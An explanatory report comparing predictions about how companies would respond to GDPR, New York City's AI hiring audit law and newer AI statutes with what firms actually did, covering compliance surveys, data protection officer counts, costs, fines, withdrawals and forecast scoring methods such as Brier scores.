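# Predictions of how firms respond to new AI rules, and what the firms did

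## Kinds of response, kinds of prediction, and how to check them

When a government proposes a rule on artificial intelligence (AI), people predict how companies will react. Officials estimate what the rule will cost, law firms warn clients about fines, trade associations ask for more time, and sometimes a company says it may leave. Some of these rules are now old enough that we can compare the predictions with what the companies did.

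Predictions have pointed in opposite directions. The research firm Forrester forecast that 80% of companies would fail to comply in 2018 with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, according to MarTech's *Forrester predicts 80% of companies will fail to comply with GDPR*. In New York City, employers were expected to comply in large numbers with a 2021 law that required a yearly independent audit of each hiring software tool it covered. About 83% of US employers already used some form of AI in hiring, according to ERE's *Artificial Intelligence Anti-Bias Law Soon to Take Effect in NYC* (2022), and audit firms spoke of an influx of business in Bloomberg Government's *New York City’s AI Hiring Bias Law Creates Hurdles for Companies* (2023). But when Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers in the law's first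 months, only 18 had posted an audit.

Lawmakers rely partly on predictions of how firms will respond when they set deadlines, penalties and exemptions. If they believe a firm's empty threat, they may weaken a law unnecessarily. If they wrongly expect firms to comply readily, they may pass a law that changes very little.

### The laws and their dates

GDPR is the oldest relevant law and governs the handling of personal data, whether or not AI is involved. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which are those used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit,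 or built into a regulated product. Colorado's AI Act was a consumer protection law about AI in similar decisions. California's SB 53 and New York State's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models and focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

| Law | Adopted | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | April 2016 | 25 May 2018 |
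| Local Law 144 (New York City) | 10 November 2021 | 5 July 2023 |
| AI Act (EU) | June 2024 | In stages: bans from 2 February 2025; general-purpose models from 2 August 2025; most other duties from 2 August 2026; high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI omnibus (EU), amending the AI Act | June 2026 | In force 27 July 2026 |
| AI Act (Colorado) | May 2024 | Never |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado), replacing the AI Act | 14 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
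| SB 53 (California) | 29 September 2025 | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York State) | 19 December 2025; final text 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Starting dates for AI rules slip. In 2022 ERE told recruiters to be ready for New York City's law by 1 January 2023, but the following April CFO (2023) told finance chiefs the date was 5 July. The AI omnibus moved the EU's duties for systems in sensitive uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Colorado postponed the start of its law from February 2026 to 30 June, and then the governor signed a narrower replacement, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act only after legislators agreed to amend it (Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency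 Law*, 2026), and signed the final text three months later (Davis Polk's *New York joins California*). These changes make predictions harder to score, because a forecast of what firms will do under a rule cannot be scored if the rule never starts.

### What a firm can do

Here, a response is anything a firm does because of a rule. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold sort responses into compliance, withdrawal and evasion, and add that firms may also try to capture the regulator. The cases in this report include other kinds of response too.

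- Comply: in 2000 Yahoo rejected a French court's demand that it remove Nazi memorabilia from sale, then removed the items under threat of fines, as Foundation for American Innovation's *The Illusion of Tech Exit* (2025) recounts.
- Comply on paper only: one New York company had no record of its applicants' gender and assumed for its bias audit that half were women, since half the country is, an auditor told Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*.
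- Withdraw, meaning end a product or not offer it in a place because of its rules: Meta threatened more than once to do this with Facebook and Instagram in Europe, according to TNW (2023).
- Delay: a company opens a chatbot to Americans in March and to Europeans in July because European rules take longer to satisfy.
- Scope itself out, meaning decide or arrange that the rule's definition does not fit: a New York employer has its recruiters give the software's score less weight than the interview, and the software is no longer an automated employment decision tool.
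- Evade: Google scanned the volumes for Google Books in the United States, where copyright law allowed a fair-use defence, and still offered the service to Europeans.
- Sue: xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged Colorado's AI Act as unconstitutional and the federal government joined the case, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*.
- Lobby for change: technology companies pressed New York's governor over the RAISE Act, and she tempered what the legislators had proposed, as the New York Law Journal (2025) reported.

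Lancieri and colleagues use "evasion" only for moving an activity to a place with lighter rules while still serving customers in the original place. The term should also cover a firm that stays where it is, weighs the likely fine and ignores the law. Forrester expected half of the firms it predicted would not comply to do this.

Firms combine these responses, and one can make another possible. In New York, vendors of hiring software successfully lobbied for a narrower definition of the tools the law covers, and Groves and colleagues found that most companies then considered their own tools exempt. Someone who checked only for open defiance would have missed both responses.

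Compliance on paper is hard to separate from compliance in substance, which means that the conduct lawmakers worried about has changed. Local Law 144 makes employers publish how often a tool favours each sex and racial group relative to the group it favours most. It sets no minimum, so an employer can obey the law and still screen people with software whose audit shows a large gap. Even the published numbers may mean little. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 of these audits and found them weakened by missing demographic data and by "test data" used in place of real applicants. A prediction that "firms will comply" can be right about the paperwork and wrong about the conduct, so the forecaster ought to say which is meant.

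Lancieri and colleagues argue that a firm's response depends mostly on how the cost of obeying a rule compares with the cost of evading it. A carmaker cannot easily evade a rule, because customs officers can seize cars at the port. A digital service can reach its users from abroad, which makes evasion far cheaper. They still judge evasion to be relatively rare, partly because firms expect governments to respond by extending the law across borders. The US Congress did so in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, after a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to hand over emails from its European data centres. A forecast of a firm's response would therefore be incomplete without the government's likely reaction.

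### Who predicts, and what they stand to gain

Regulators often publish an official estimate of a proposed rule's costs and benefits, called an impact assessment. The officials who write it usually want the rule to pass, so they have a reason to keep the cost figure low, while the firms that supply the data have a reason to push it up. Economists have compared such estimates with what firms later spent. Sometimes nobody produces an estimate. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complained on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that Colorado had offered no quantitative analysis of what its new rules would cost business.

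The Chamber, which describes itself as the world's largest business federation, has a stake in what it forecasts. In its letter, it calls some of Colorado's requirements operationally infeasible and asks for at least twelve more months after the final rules appear. The claim of infeasibility helps the Chamber's members if the state believes it, whether or not it is true. It may still be true, because trade associations hear from the people who will have to do the work, and regulators often don't.

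Law firms predict enforcement in free bulletins that also advertise their services. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a typical example, appeared just after New York State's auditors found the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". It concludes that employers may now face a stricter approach and should act early. That could well be right, but lawyers lose little by warning of a crackdown that never comes and may lose clients by wrongly telling them to relax, so their warnings are biased toward predicting strict enforcement.

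Firms that sell compliance gain most directly. When New York's law arrived, the people reporters asked about demand for audits were often auditors. Jacob Appel of the audit firm ORCAA reported "more interest than ever". Another was Victoria Lipnic, a former acting chair of the federal agency that polices job discrimination and by then a partner at a firm that conducts AI audits. Audit firms had also argued for the independent-audit requirement while the city was writing its rules. Their reports of rising demand may have been accurate, since a few dozen clients can swamp a small firm, but they were a poor guide to the behaviour of thousands of employers who never contacted an auditor.

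Companies that threaten to leave know their own costs and plans better than any outsider, but they also have the strongest motive to exaggerate. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, issued a warning over Europe's rules, then said about a day later that the company had "no plans to leave". Such threats are very easy to make and, as that case suggests, fairly easy to withdraw.

Academics have less money at stake, though they are not always neutral. Groves and colleagues disclose that some of the researchers who studied New York's audits had filed comments on the draft rules. Academics' forecasts also tend to be broad. Lancieri and colleagues expect that the EU will not achieve a "Brussels Effect" for AI, in which firms apply EU rules worldwide or other governments copy them. The prediction has no date, and no single event would settle it.

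Forecasting platforms give people good incentives to be accurate. On a site such as Metaculus, volunteers give probabilities on dated questions and build a reputation for accuracy, while on prediction markets people bet money. But the platforms can only cover questions that somebody can settle clearly, which rules out questions like "will employers take these audits seriously?"

### Checking a prediction

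A prediction has to be specific enough to be wrong. It needs a resolution criterion, which is an observation fixed in advance that will show whether the prediction came true. Much of what experts said about New York's law had none. Eli Freedberg, an employment lawyer, thought in July 2023 that "a lot of companies might be considering" a pause in their use of AI tools, which no fact could contradict. A version with a resolution criterion would be that, by 31 December 2023, at least one in ten of the employers in a given survey will say they stopped using a hiring tool because of the law. Forrester's forecast is more specific because it has a number and a year, but it leaves open who decides whether a company complies with GDPR, which is a long regulation.

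Someone other than the firm should measure the outcome, because firms have reasons to describe themselves as compliant and outsiders often cannot see enough to contradict them. Wright and colleagues sent 155 students to look for audits and notices on employers' websites, and the students mostly found nothing. An employer with no audit on its site might have been breaking the law, but it might also have used no software of the kind the law covers, decided that its software fell outside the definition, or commissioned an audit and kept it private. The researchers use the term null compliance for cases where an outsider finds no required disclosure and cannot tell whether the firm broke the law or was not covered by it. They could therefore report how many employers had visibly complied but not how many had broken the law. Regulators' figures need checking too, since the state's auditors found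 inaccurate compliance reviews among the faults in New York City's enforcement.

Another difficulty is attribution, or whether the outcome would have happened without the rule. A company that launches a chatbot in Europe four months late may have been waiting for its lawyers, for translations, or for spare computing capacity. In New York, employers also had to consider federal discrimination law. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing an audit could give evidence to a federal regulator or a plaintiff, so an employer that published nothing may have been responding to federal law as much as to the city's. The best evidence is usually a comparison with similar firms that the rule does not cover. Comparing conduct before and after the rule's starting date can mislead, because companies may change their conduct earlier, when regulation is only a threat. *Ruling by bullying*, an article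 in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, describes this effect.

Forecasts can also be checked against the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. By May 2023, besides Meta's threats, Google had threatened to pull its search engine from Australia, WhatsApp to block its service in the UK, and Microsoft to remove Windows from some US states. TNW noted that none had followed through. This suggests a low rate, but four companies are too few to estimate it precisely. If companies carried out 30% of such threats, four in a row would still go unfulfilled about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The journalist also chose the cases to make a point about empty rhetoric. And a threat may go unfulfilled because the government gave way, in which case the base rate is a poor guide to what the company would have done otherwise.

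The other tool is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a company threatens to withdraw from a country, one forecaster puts the chance at 70% and another at 10%, and the company stays. The first forecaster scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 and the second (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If the company had left, the scores would have been 0.09 and 0.81. Unlikely things do happen, so the average over many cases is a better measure than any single score. If both gave the same answers for ten threats and one of the ten companies left, the first would average 0.45 and the second 0.09. Someone who answered 50% every time would average 0.25, which is better than the first forecaster.

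The score works only on probabilities, and hardly any of the people quoted about these laws gave one. Forrester's 80% is a forecast of a share of companies, not a probability, so it can be judged by how far the true share was from 80%, if anyone measured it.

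## GDPR: predictions of compliance, staffing, spending and fines

GDPR is a good first comparison because forecasters made predictions about it with figures and dates, and the law has applied for more than eight years. It covers any organisation that handles personal data while selling to people in the EU or monitoring their behaviour, wherever that organisation is. A firm must know what personal data it holds, have a legal ground for using it, and be able to show a regulator that it follows the rules. If it relies on consent, people must consent through a clear action, so a pre-ticked box no longer counts. People can ask to see their data, move it elsewhere or have it deleted. Some organisations must also appoint a data protection officer, an expert who monitors compliance and deals with the regulator.

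The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 4% limit applies to firms with turnover above €500 million. National data protection authorities enforce the law. The authority in the country where a multinational has its European headquarters usually leads any case against it. For several of the largest American technology companies, that country is Ireland.

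### Compliance

A year before GDPR applied, Gartner (2017), a technology research firm, predicted that more than half of the companies covered by the law would not fully comply by the end of 2018. Later in 2017, Forrester predicted that 80% would not comply by May 2018. It expected half of those firms to try to comply and fail, and MarTech reported that Forrester expected the rest to break the law on purpose.

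No regulator inspects every firm, so the evidence on both forecasts comes from surveys in which firms assess themselves. The most useful series comes from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a trade body for people who handle data protection, and the accounting firm EY. They sent the survey to subscribers of IAPP's daily newsletter, about half of whom were IAPP members, and kept only responses from people who work on privacy inside an organisation.

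| Year | Replies | How respondents rated their firm | "Fully compliant" | Upper part of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550 | Score from 0 to 10 | No separate figure | 44% (scores of 8 to 10) |
| 2019 | 370 | Named levels | 9% | 45% ("fully" or "very") |
| 2021 | 473 | Named levels | 20% | 63% ("fully" or "very") |

Reported GDPR compliance was almost the same in 2018 and 2019. The survey figures fell from 44% to 9% because they count different answers. IAPP (2018) gave 44% as the share of firms that considered themselves "fully compliant or close to it", while the 9% in IAPP's *Only 9% of Privacy Pros Report Full Compliance with GDPR, Research Finds* (2019) leaves out the 36% who chose "very compliant". Including them gives 45%.

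The later rise is also less certain because the mix of respondents had changed by the time Fazlioglu (2021), in *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report 2021*, reported the 63%. In 2018, 53% of American firms gave themselves 8 or more, against 38% of EU firms, and IAPP wondered whether this was "cowboy bravado". By 2021, 54% of respondents worked for organisations headquartered in the US and only 16% for organisations headquartered in the EU, so some of the improvement may just come from more Americans answering.

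Gartner correctly predicted that more than half of firms would fall short of full compliance. In 2019, 91% of respondents did not claim full compliance, though the prediction was easy to get right because the law is so long. Forrester's prediction of 80% is harder to judge because Forrester did not specify what level of compliance it meant. In 2019, 55% of firms rated themselves below "very compliant" and 91% rated themselves below "fully compliant", so 80% was too high by the first standard and too low by the second.

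Firms were worse at predicting their own progress. Capgemini's *Championing Data Protection and Privacy Report* (2019) found that 28% of firms were compliant. A year earlier, 78% had told Capgemini they would be ready by May 2018. IAPP's 2018 respondents were also too optimistic. Among those not yet fully compliant, 47% expected to be within six months or by the end of the year. If that group is the 56% who scored below 8, and all of the 47% had met their timetable, about 70% of firms would have been compliant by then (44% plus 47% of 56%), and Gartner's prediction would have been wrong. The share was 45% the following year, which suggests that most of them missed their timetable.

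Self-reports like these can show how confident privacy staff feel, and roughly how that changes when the survey wording stays the same, but not how many firms obey the law. Respondents work for organisations that already employ someone to look after privacy, which probably makes the results too favourable. Respondents may also judge their firms too harshly, since experts see faults that managers would miss, and 65% of those surveyed in 2018 thought their budget was too small. *GDPR compliance since May 2018* (Mikkelsen, Soller and colleagues, 2019), a McKinsey report, found that as many as half of companies were relying on temporary controls and manual processes. It is unclear whether such companies would call themselves compliant.

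People are gloomier about compliance when asked about firms other than their own. For its *DPO survey* (2024), the privacy campaign group noyb questioned more than 1,000 data protection professionals, and 74% said that an authority walking into an average company would find "relevant violations". The group wants stricter enforcement and has an interest in that result, but the respondents were insiders with less reason to flatter the average company than their own.

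Forrester predicted that half of the non-compliant firms, or 40% of all firms under GDPR, would break the law as a business decision. None of the published results measure that. The nearest figure is from IAPP's 2018 survey, where 19% of respondents short of full compliance said they would "never" reach it. If IAPP asked only the 56% who scored below 8, the share is about 11% of the firms GDPR covered. If it also asked those who scored 8 or 9, the share could be higher, but not above 19%.

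Firms that answered "never" may not have been defying the law. Firms with 75,000 or more employees gave that answer most often (27%), yet 61% of firms that size rated themselves 8 or higher, more than in any other size group. The numbers in that group are small, but the answer looks like an admission that a huge company will always have some forgotten database. No more than 3% of respondents said their firm was doing nothing to prepare.

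These surveys are weak evidence that Forrester's 40% was too high, because they would tend to miss the firms Forrester had in mind. A firm that had deliberately decided to ignore GDPR would be unlikely to employ a privacy officer who reads a privacy newsletter.

### Staffing

In April 2016, days after the European Parliament passed GDPR, IAPP forecast that organisations would need at least 28,000 data protection officers, as reported in The Drum's *EU privacy laws will require 28,000 new data protection professionals* (2016). The law requires an officer in every public authority, and in any organisation whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data "on a large scale". Because the law gives no number for "large scale", IAPP had to guess which organisations would meet the test. It built the total like this:

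| Group | Assumption | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-financial EU firms with more than 250 staff | All in information and communication; up to half in transport, hospitality and professional services; elsewhere, those with at least 5,000 staff | 11,790 |
| Financial institutions | All | 7,226 |
| Life insurers | All | 535 |
| US companies | The 4,500 in Safe Harbor, a former scheme for sending European data to the United States | 4,500 |
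| EU public bodies | 19 million employees, 1,000 per body, five bodies to an officer | About 4,000 |

That November the forecast grew to 75,000 officers worldwide. Pfeifle and Heimes, in *Study*, kept the EU figures and doubled the American one to 9,000, because only half of the US companies that expected to comply had belonged to Safe Harbor. They then used the American figure to estimate the number in other countries in proportion to trade. The United States accounted for 17.1% of the EU's trade, so 9,000 officers there implied about 52,600 outside the EU (9,000 ÷ 0.171). The EU groups in the table add roughly 23,500, for a total of about 76,000. The headline has "at least 75,000" and the text has "as many as 75,000", so it is unclear whether the figure was a minimum or a maximum.

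By May 2019 about 500,000 organisations in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) had registered a data protection officer. Fennessy (2019) estimated this figure in *Study*, also for IAPP, by collecting about 376,000 registrations from authorities in 12 countries and extrapolating to the rest. Fennessy acknowledged that IAPP's forecast "fell far short of the reality".

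The forecast of 75,000 data protection officers was too low, though by less than a comparison with the 500,000 registered organisations suggests. The forecast mostly counted positions, and one officer can serve several organisations. In France, 51,866 organisations shared 17,905 officers, or nearly three organisations per officer, according to *GDPR at One Year* (Fennessy, 2019). Sharing was less common in Ireland, where 1,185 organisations had just over 900 officers. Nearly 200,000 of the registered organisations were in Germany, which had required such officers before GDPR, so most of those can't be counted as a response to the new law. The 75,000 also included more than 50,000 positions outside the EU, most of which wouldn't appear in European registers.

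A fairer comparison excludes Germany and the rest of the world, leaving about 300,000 organisations. If they shared data protection officers at the French rate, they would have about 100,000, and at the Irish rate about 230,000. IAPP forecast about 23,500 for the whole EU, including Germany, which was too low by a factor of roughly four to ten.

IAPP's forecast was too low mostly because it left out many organisations that needed an officer. To be "conservative", it excluded every firm with fewer than 250 employees, while acknowledging that many of them would need one. By May 2019, 32,863 organisations in the UK alone had a registered officer, more than IAPP had originally forecast for Europe and the United States combined. IAPP also undercounted public bodies. It divided the number of public employees by 1,000 to get 19,000 bodies across the EU, but the law covers every public authority,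 including small village town halls. In France alone, 16,000 public bodies registered.

IAPP also counted only the officers it thought the law required, but many firms appointed one without being required to. In its 2018 survey, 48% of the firms that had appointed an officer because of GDPR said they had no obligation to, but found the role valuable. Pfeifle and Heimes had earlier reported that 80% of respondents to a survey planned to appoint an officer, and remarked that firms were "erring on the side of caution", but they did not adjust the forecast for this.

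IAPP's prediction of 28,000 was far too low, even though IAPP had a commercial reason to exaggerate demand. It sells training and certificates for data protection officers, and its article announcing the number recommended those certificates. Perhaps a trade body that expects journalists to repeat its number would rather publish a safe minimum than a best guess.

Peters (2016), in *75,000 Data Protection Officers Needed By 2018 To Handle EU Law*, reported that nine in ten respondents expected to give the role to someone already on staff, so the registrations did not mean that half a million people got new jobs. The total does not measure compliance either, because IAPP could not say how many organisations should have registered. Ireland's regulator was planning to remind public bodies that had not yet done so.

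IAPP changed its method when Brazil's data protection law took effect in 2020. Its estimates now ranged from 12,100 officers, counting only large companies, to about 669,100, depending on its assumptions about who would need one, and a literal reading of the law gave 4.5 million. IAPP's *Study* therefore started from what had happened in Europe. Brazil's economy was about a tenth the size of the EU's, so it forecast a tenth of Europe's 500,000, or 50,000 officers. Starting from an observed outcome was an improvement, but the forecast relied on the size of the economy, and Fennessy had found that the number of businesses in a country predicted registrations better.

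### Spending

The best-known cost projection, by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin in *Fortune*, was $150 billion for large American firms alone. Truth on the Market, a blog generally sceptical of regulation, repeated it on GDPR's first anniversary under the words "Compliance costs are astronomical". Castro and McLaughlin started from a survey by the accounting firm PwC of 200 companies with more than 500 employees, taken before the law applied. Of these companies, 68% planned to spend between $1 million and $10 million on GDPR, and another 9% more than that. The United States has over 19,000 firms of that size.

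If firms above the middle band are counted at $10 million each, the total approaches $150 billion only when every firm in the band also spends $10 million (19,000 × 77% × $10 million, or about $146 billion). The total is $88 billion if firms in the band spend $5.5 million on average, the midpoint, and $30 billion if they spend $1 million each. Castro and McLaughlin wrote only that costs "could reach" $150 billion. The projection also assumes that all 19,000 firms would have to comply with a European law and would spend like the 200 in the survey.

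In IAPP's 2018 survey, organisations under GDPR put their total cost at about $3 million on average. They had already spent $1.3 million of that, and the rest was a forecast. American firms averaged about $2.7 million, a third of the $7.9 million per firm implied by the $150 billion estimate. If 19,000 firms each spent $2.7 million, the total would be about $51 billion.

Organisations with fewer than 5,000 employees expected to spend about $0.9 million in all, against $5.6 million for those with 75,000 or more. Most American firms with over 500 employees have fewer than 5,000, so the total could be nearer $17 billion. That is probably somewhat low, because IAPP's smallest group also includes firms with under 500 staff. The averages may also miss the largest spenders. Microsoft put 1,600 engineers on GDPR, which must have cost well over $10 million. Even so, Castro and McLaughlin's figure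 looks several times too high.

Average spending on privacy of all kinds fell from $2.1 million per organisation in 2017 to $1 million in 2018, mostly because the biggest companies had finished their GDPR projects, and then to $622,000 in 2019. It recovered to $873,000 by 2021, when firms were also dealing with new laws in California and Brazil. Projections based on budgets set just before the GDPR deadline would therefore have overstated the yearly cost. Smaller firms spent more for their size. In 2018, those with under 5,000 employees spent $305 per employee on privacy, while the largest spent $15. A total for the whole economy hides that difference, which matters for the forecasts that smaller companies would lose business or leave.

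### Fines

Warnings about fines tended to quote the legal maximum rather than forecast actual fines. IAPP (2019), in interviews marking the GDPR's first anniversary, joked that the big accounting firms had put "BEWARE OF 4% OF GLOBAL TURNOVER!" at the foot of their sales slides. It also recalled that everyone had expected a massive fine, or a major investigation of a big technology company, shortly after the deadline, but nothing happened. Cristina Cabella, IBM's chief privacy officer, remembered not expecting much and compared the mood to the fear of computer failures at the start of 2000. That was a good prediction if Cabella made it at the time, but the remark dates from a year later.

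European authorities had imposed about €56 million in GDPR fines by February 2019. That figure covers about nine months, though people often call it the first-year total. France's €50 million fine on Google made up almost 90% of it. Austria's first fine was €7,000.

Total GDPR fines later grew more than a hundredfold. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) puts them at €7.1 billion from May 2018 to 10 January 2026, with about €1.2 billion in the latest year. Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon in July 2021 exceeded all earlier GDPR fines combined, according to Fazlioglu. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, still the largest GDPR fine, and TikTok €530 million in April 2025. These three fines make up about a third of the €7.1 billion.

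The total is approximate. DLA Piper counts only public fines, the French figures may include penalties under other privacy rules, and courts have overturned or reduced some fines on appeal. Amazon lost its first appeal in March 2025. TikTok was still appealing when RTÉ, Ireland's national broadcaster, reported the figures in *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued*.

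Fines became as enormous as some people had expected, but several years later than they had predicted. Part of the delay was legal, because authorities could not use GDPR's penalties for conduct before May 2018, so much of their early work still fell under older, weaker laws. By May 2019 Ireland's regulator had opened 52 formal inquiries under GDPR, 18 of them into large technology companies, and had not yet finished any with a penalty. Cross-border cases go slowly because the lead authority has to consult its counterparts in other countries. The EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2024) also describes how workloads grew quickly and some authorities had far fewer resources than others. The Meta fine concerned data transfers to the United States that became much harder to defend after a 2020 ruling by the EU's highest court, which forecasters in 2018 could not have known about.

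The 4% figure was also a poor predictor of the size of fines. Meta's record fine was about 1% of its 2022 revenue of roughly $117 billion.

An ordinary company remained unlikely to be fined. In IAPP's 2019 survey, 2% of respondents said their organisation had received a fine. noyb's *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* gives a similarly low share for cases that reach the authorities. France's regulator received 11,077 complaints in 2018 and carried out 310 investigations. It issued 49 formal orders, most of which the organisations obeyed, and imposed 10 fines. Big technology companies have received nine of the ten largest fines in Europe. A lawyer who warned clients in 2018 that regulators would eventually impose billions in fines was correct, but the warning overstated the danger for most of those clients.

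Forrester had qualified its forecast by saying that a successful case against a well-known giant would change the balance of cost and risk for everyone else. Privacy staff partly agree. When noyb asked them what moves decision makers towards compliance, 67.4% named a fine on their own company and 61.5% a fine on another organisation. IAPP's surveys show no sudden effect, since the share of firms calling themselves "fully" or "very" compliant in 2019, after the Google fine, was about the same as the top group in 2018. The share had risen to 63% by mid-2021, around the time of the Amazon fine, but a larger proportion of respondents were American by then, so it is unclear from the surveys whether large fines caused the increase.

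## GDPR: predictions that firms would leave Europe or lose business

In the months before GDPR took effect in May 2018, some people predicted that it would end targeted online advertising, according to Clearcode, which builds advertising software. Some expected the whole advertising technology industry to collapse. Buckley, Caulfield and Becker recount in *It may be a pain in the backside but* (2021) that academics suggested some companies would cut back what they offered in the EU to avoid the law.

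*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of the studies on GDPR, lists older warnings about small firms, going back to 2011. That year Julie Brill, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that large firms have more money and technical staff to comply with privacy rules. In 2015 Campbell and colleagues added that people may be more willing to give consent to a big company.

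Supporters expected the GDPR to make foreign companies selling to Europeans follow the same rules as their European rivals. Ciriani, of the French telecoms operator Orange, made that argument in 2015 but worried that the costs might outweigh the gains. The European Commission estimated that the law could save businesses up to €2.3 billion a year. Supporters also hoped that the rest of the world would adopt European standards, an outcome known as the Brussels Effect.

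Only the Commission attached a number to its prediction. The others can be judged on direction, but only roughly on size.

### Firms that withdrew

Some firms did leave Europe, but it is unclear what share. Drawbridge, an American advertising technology company, pulled out before GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 and planned to stop buying advertising there. That day, many American news sites became unavailable to European visitors. Clearcode reported both events but did not say how many sites were affected or how many later reopened.

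Blocking Europeans makes sense for a local American newspaper because it earns very little from them, and the maximum fine does not shrink with the number of European readers. Some publishers with more to lose from blocking changed how they sold advertising instead. In Europe, The New York Times stopped using open advertising exchanges, which auction ad space automatically. It went back to direct deals and to advertisements matched to the content of the page, and its advertising revenue grew.

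Meta stayed in Europe despite threatening to withdraw Facebook and Instagram, and TNW listed its threats among those never carried out. They came from the dispute over sending Europeans' data to the United States, which also led to Meta's record fine. The EU and the United States agreed in principle on a new arrangement for such transfers in 2022, and the Commission approved it in July 2023. Meta never had to choose between stopping the transfers and leaving, so the case is poor evidence of what it would have done if it had.

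### Venture investment and data storage

Companies that leave Europe are easier to count than companies that never start because they can't raise money. To estimate how many never start, most economists who study GDPR use a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how an outcome changed for firms the law covers with how it changed over the same period for similar firms elsewhere, and treat the difference as the effect of the law.

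Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, applied the method to venture capital, the money that investors put into young companies. Their main comparison was with start-ups in the United States. The rounded figures in MediaPost's *GDPR Chill* are enough to reproduce the logic:

1. Investment in EU start-ups was about flat from 2017 to 2018, so it ended at 1.0 times its starting level.
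2. Investment in start-ups in the United States and elsewhere rose by 50%, to 1.5 times its starting level.
3. If EU investment would have grown at the same rate without GDPR, it would also have reached 1.5.
4. The actual figure of 1.0 is a third below 1.5 (1.0 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.67), so the estimated effect is a fall of about 33%.

That is close to the 36% in AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished In The Wake Of GDPR*, which reported on the journal version of the research. The figure means that European start-ups missed out on growth that start-ups elsewhere had, not that they received a third less money than the year before. MediaPost reported that investment within the EU had fallen by 36%, although the same article described it as flat.

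The result depends heavily on the third step, which is an assumption. If European investment would have grown by only 25% without the law, the same arithmetic gives a fall of 20% (1.0 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). The method also assumes that GDPR did not affect the comparison group, which is doubtful because investors can move money between countries. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* notes that European entrepreneurs rely on American investors to make up for a shortage of capital at home. If GDPR led some of those investors to back American companies instead, the comparison counts that money twice, as a loss in Europe and as growth in the United States.

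There are still good reasons to think that GDPR caused part of the gap. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, reports that the effect was strongest for newer ventures, those that relied on data and those that sold to consumers. It was much weaker between the law's adoption in 2016 and its start in 2018. There is no obvious reason why a general European slowdown would follow that pattern. Johnson adds that foreign investors cut back more than local ones, perhaps because they were less sure what the law would cost.

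ITIF, a Washington think tank critical of the law, reported in *Venture capital invested in EU technology firms has fallen* (2018) that the money invested had fallen by more than 50% and the number of deals by 18%. It based these figures on the first version of the research, which came out six months after the deadline, and said the research had "validated" predictions that GDPR would make European technology firms less competitive globally. The version later published in a journal also found a fall in deals, but put it at 26%. A shortfall in investment over a few months could not settle a claim about global competitiveness.

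In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues used the same method on seven years of records from a cloud computing provider, which Johnson identifies as Microsoft. Compared with similar American firms, EU firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. Records of actual use are better evidence than survey answers, but these cover only one provider's customers.

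Demirer and colleagues estimate that GDPR had the same effect as a 22% rise in the cost of data, but raised total production costs by only 0.1% to 0.6%, because data is a small part of what most firms spend. Koski and Valmari, whose work Johnson reviews, compared almost 267,000 EU and American firms and found no clear effect on profit margins overall, though margins fell by 1.9% in data-intensive industries such as banking and communications. Predictions that GDPR would damage business were therefore much too pessimistic for the average firm, though right for firms that depend heavily on data.

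Storing less personal data was also one of the law's aims. Economists can put a price on lost investment more easily than on privacy, and Johnson concedes that researchers may have neglected the law's intended effects. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) reviewed 125 empirical papers on EU data protection law in *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness*. They warn that writers often present a finding about one part of GDPR, such as consent, as a verdict on the whole.

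### Apps that disappeared

The largest estimated effect on products is for mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between July 2016 and October 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store each quarter until autumn 2017, and 600,000 left in the quarter when GDPR took effect. Over the year around the deadline, 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%.

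Janßen and colleagues tried using developers in Israel, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Taiwan as a comparison group, but none of these countries was suitable. In the year after the deadline, 42.1% of apps by EU developers left the store, compared with between 37.7% and 50% in the six other countries, so a difference-in-differences estimate would be about zero. They conclude that GDPR affected the whole world, even where it protected neither the developer nor the users. But a worldwide cause unrelated to GDPR would produce the same numbers.

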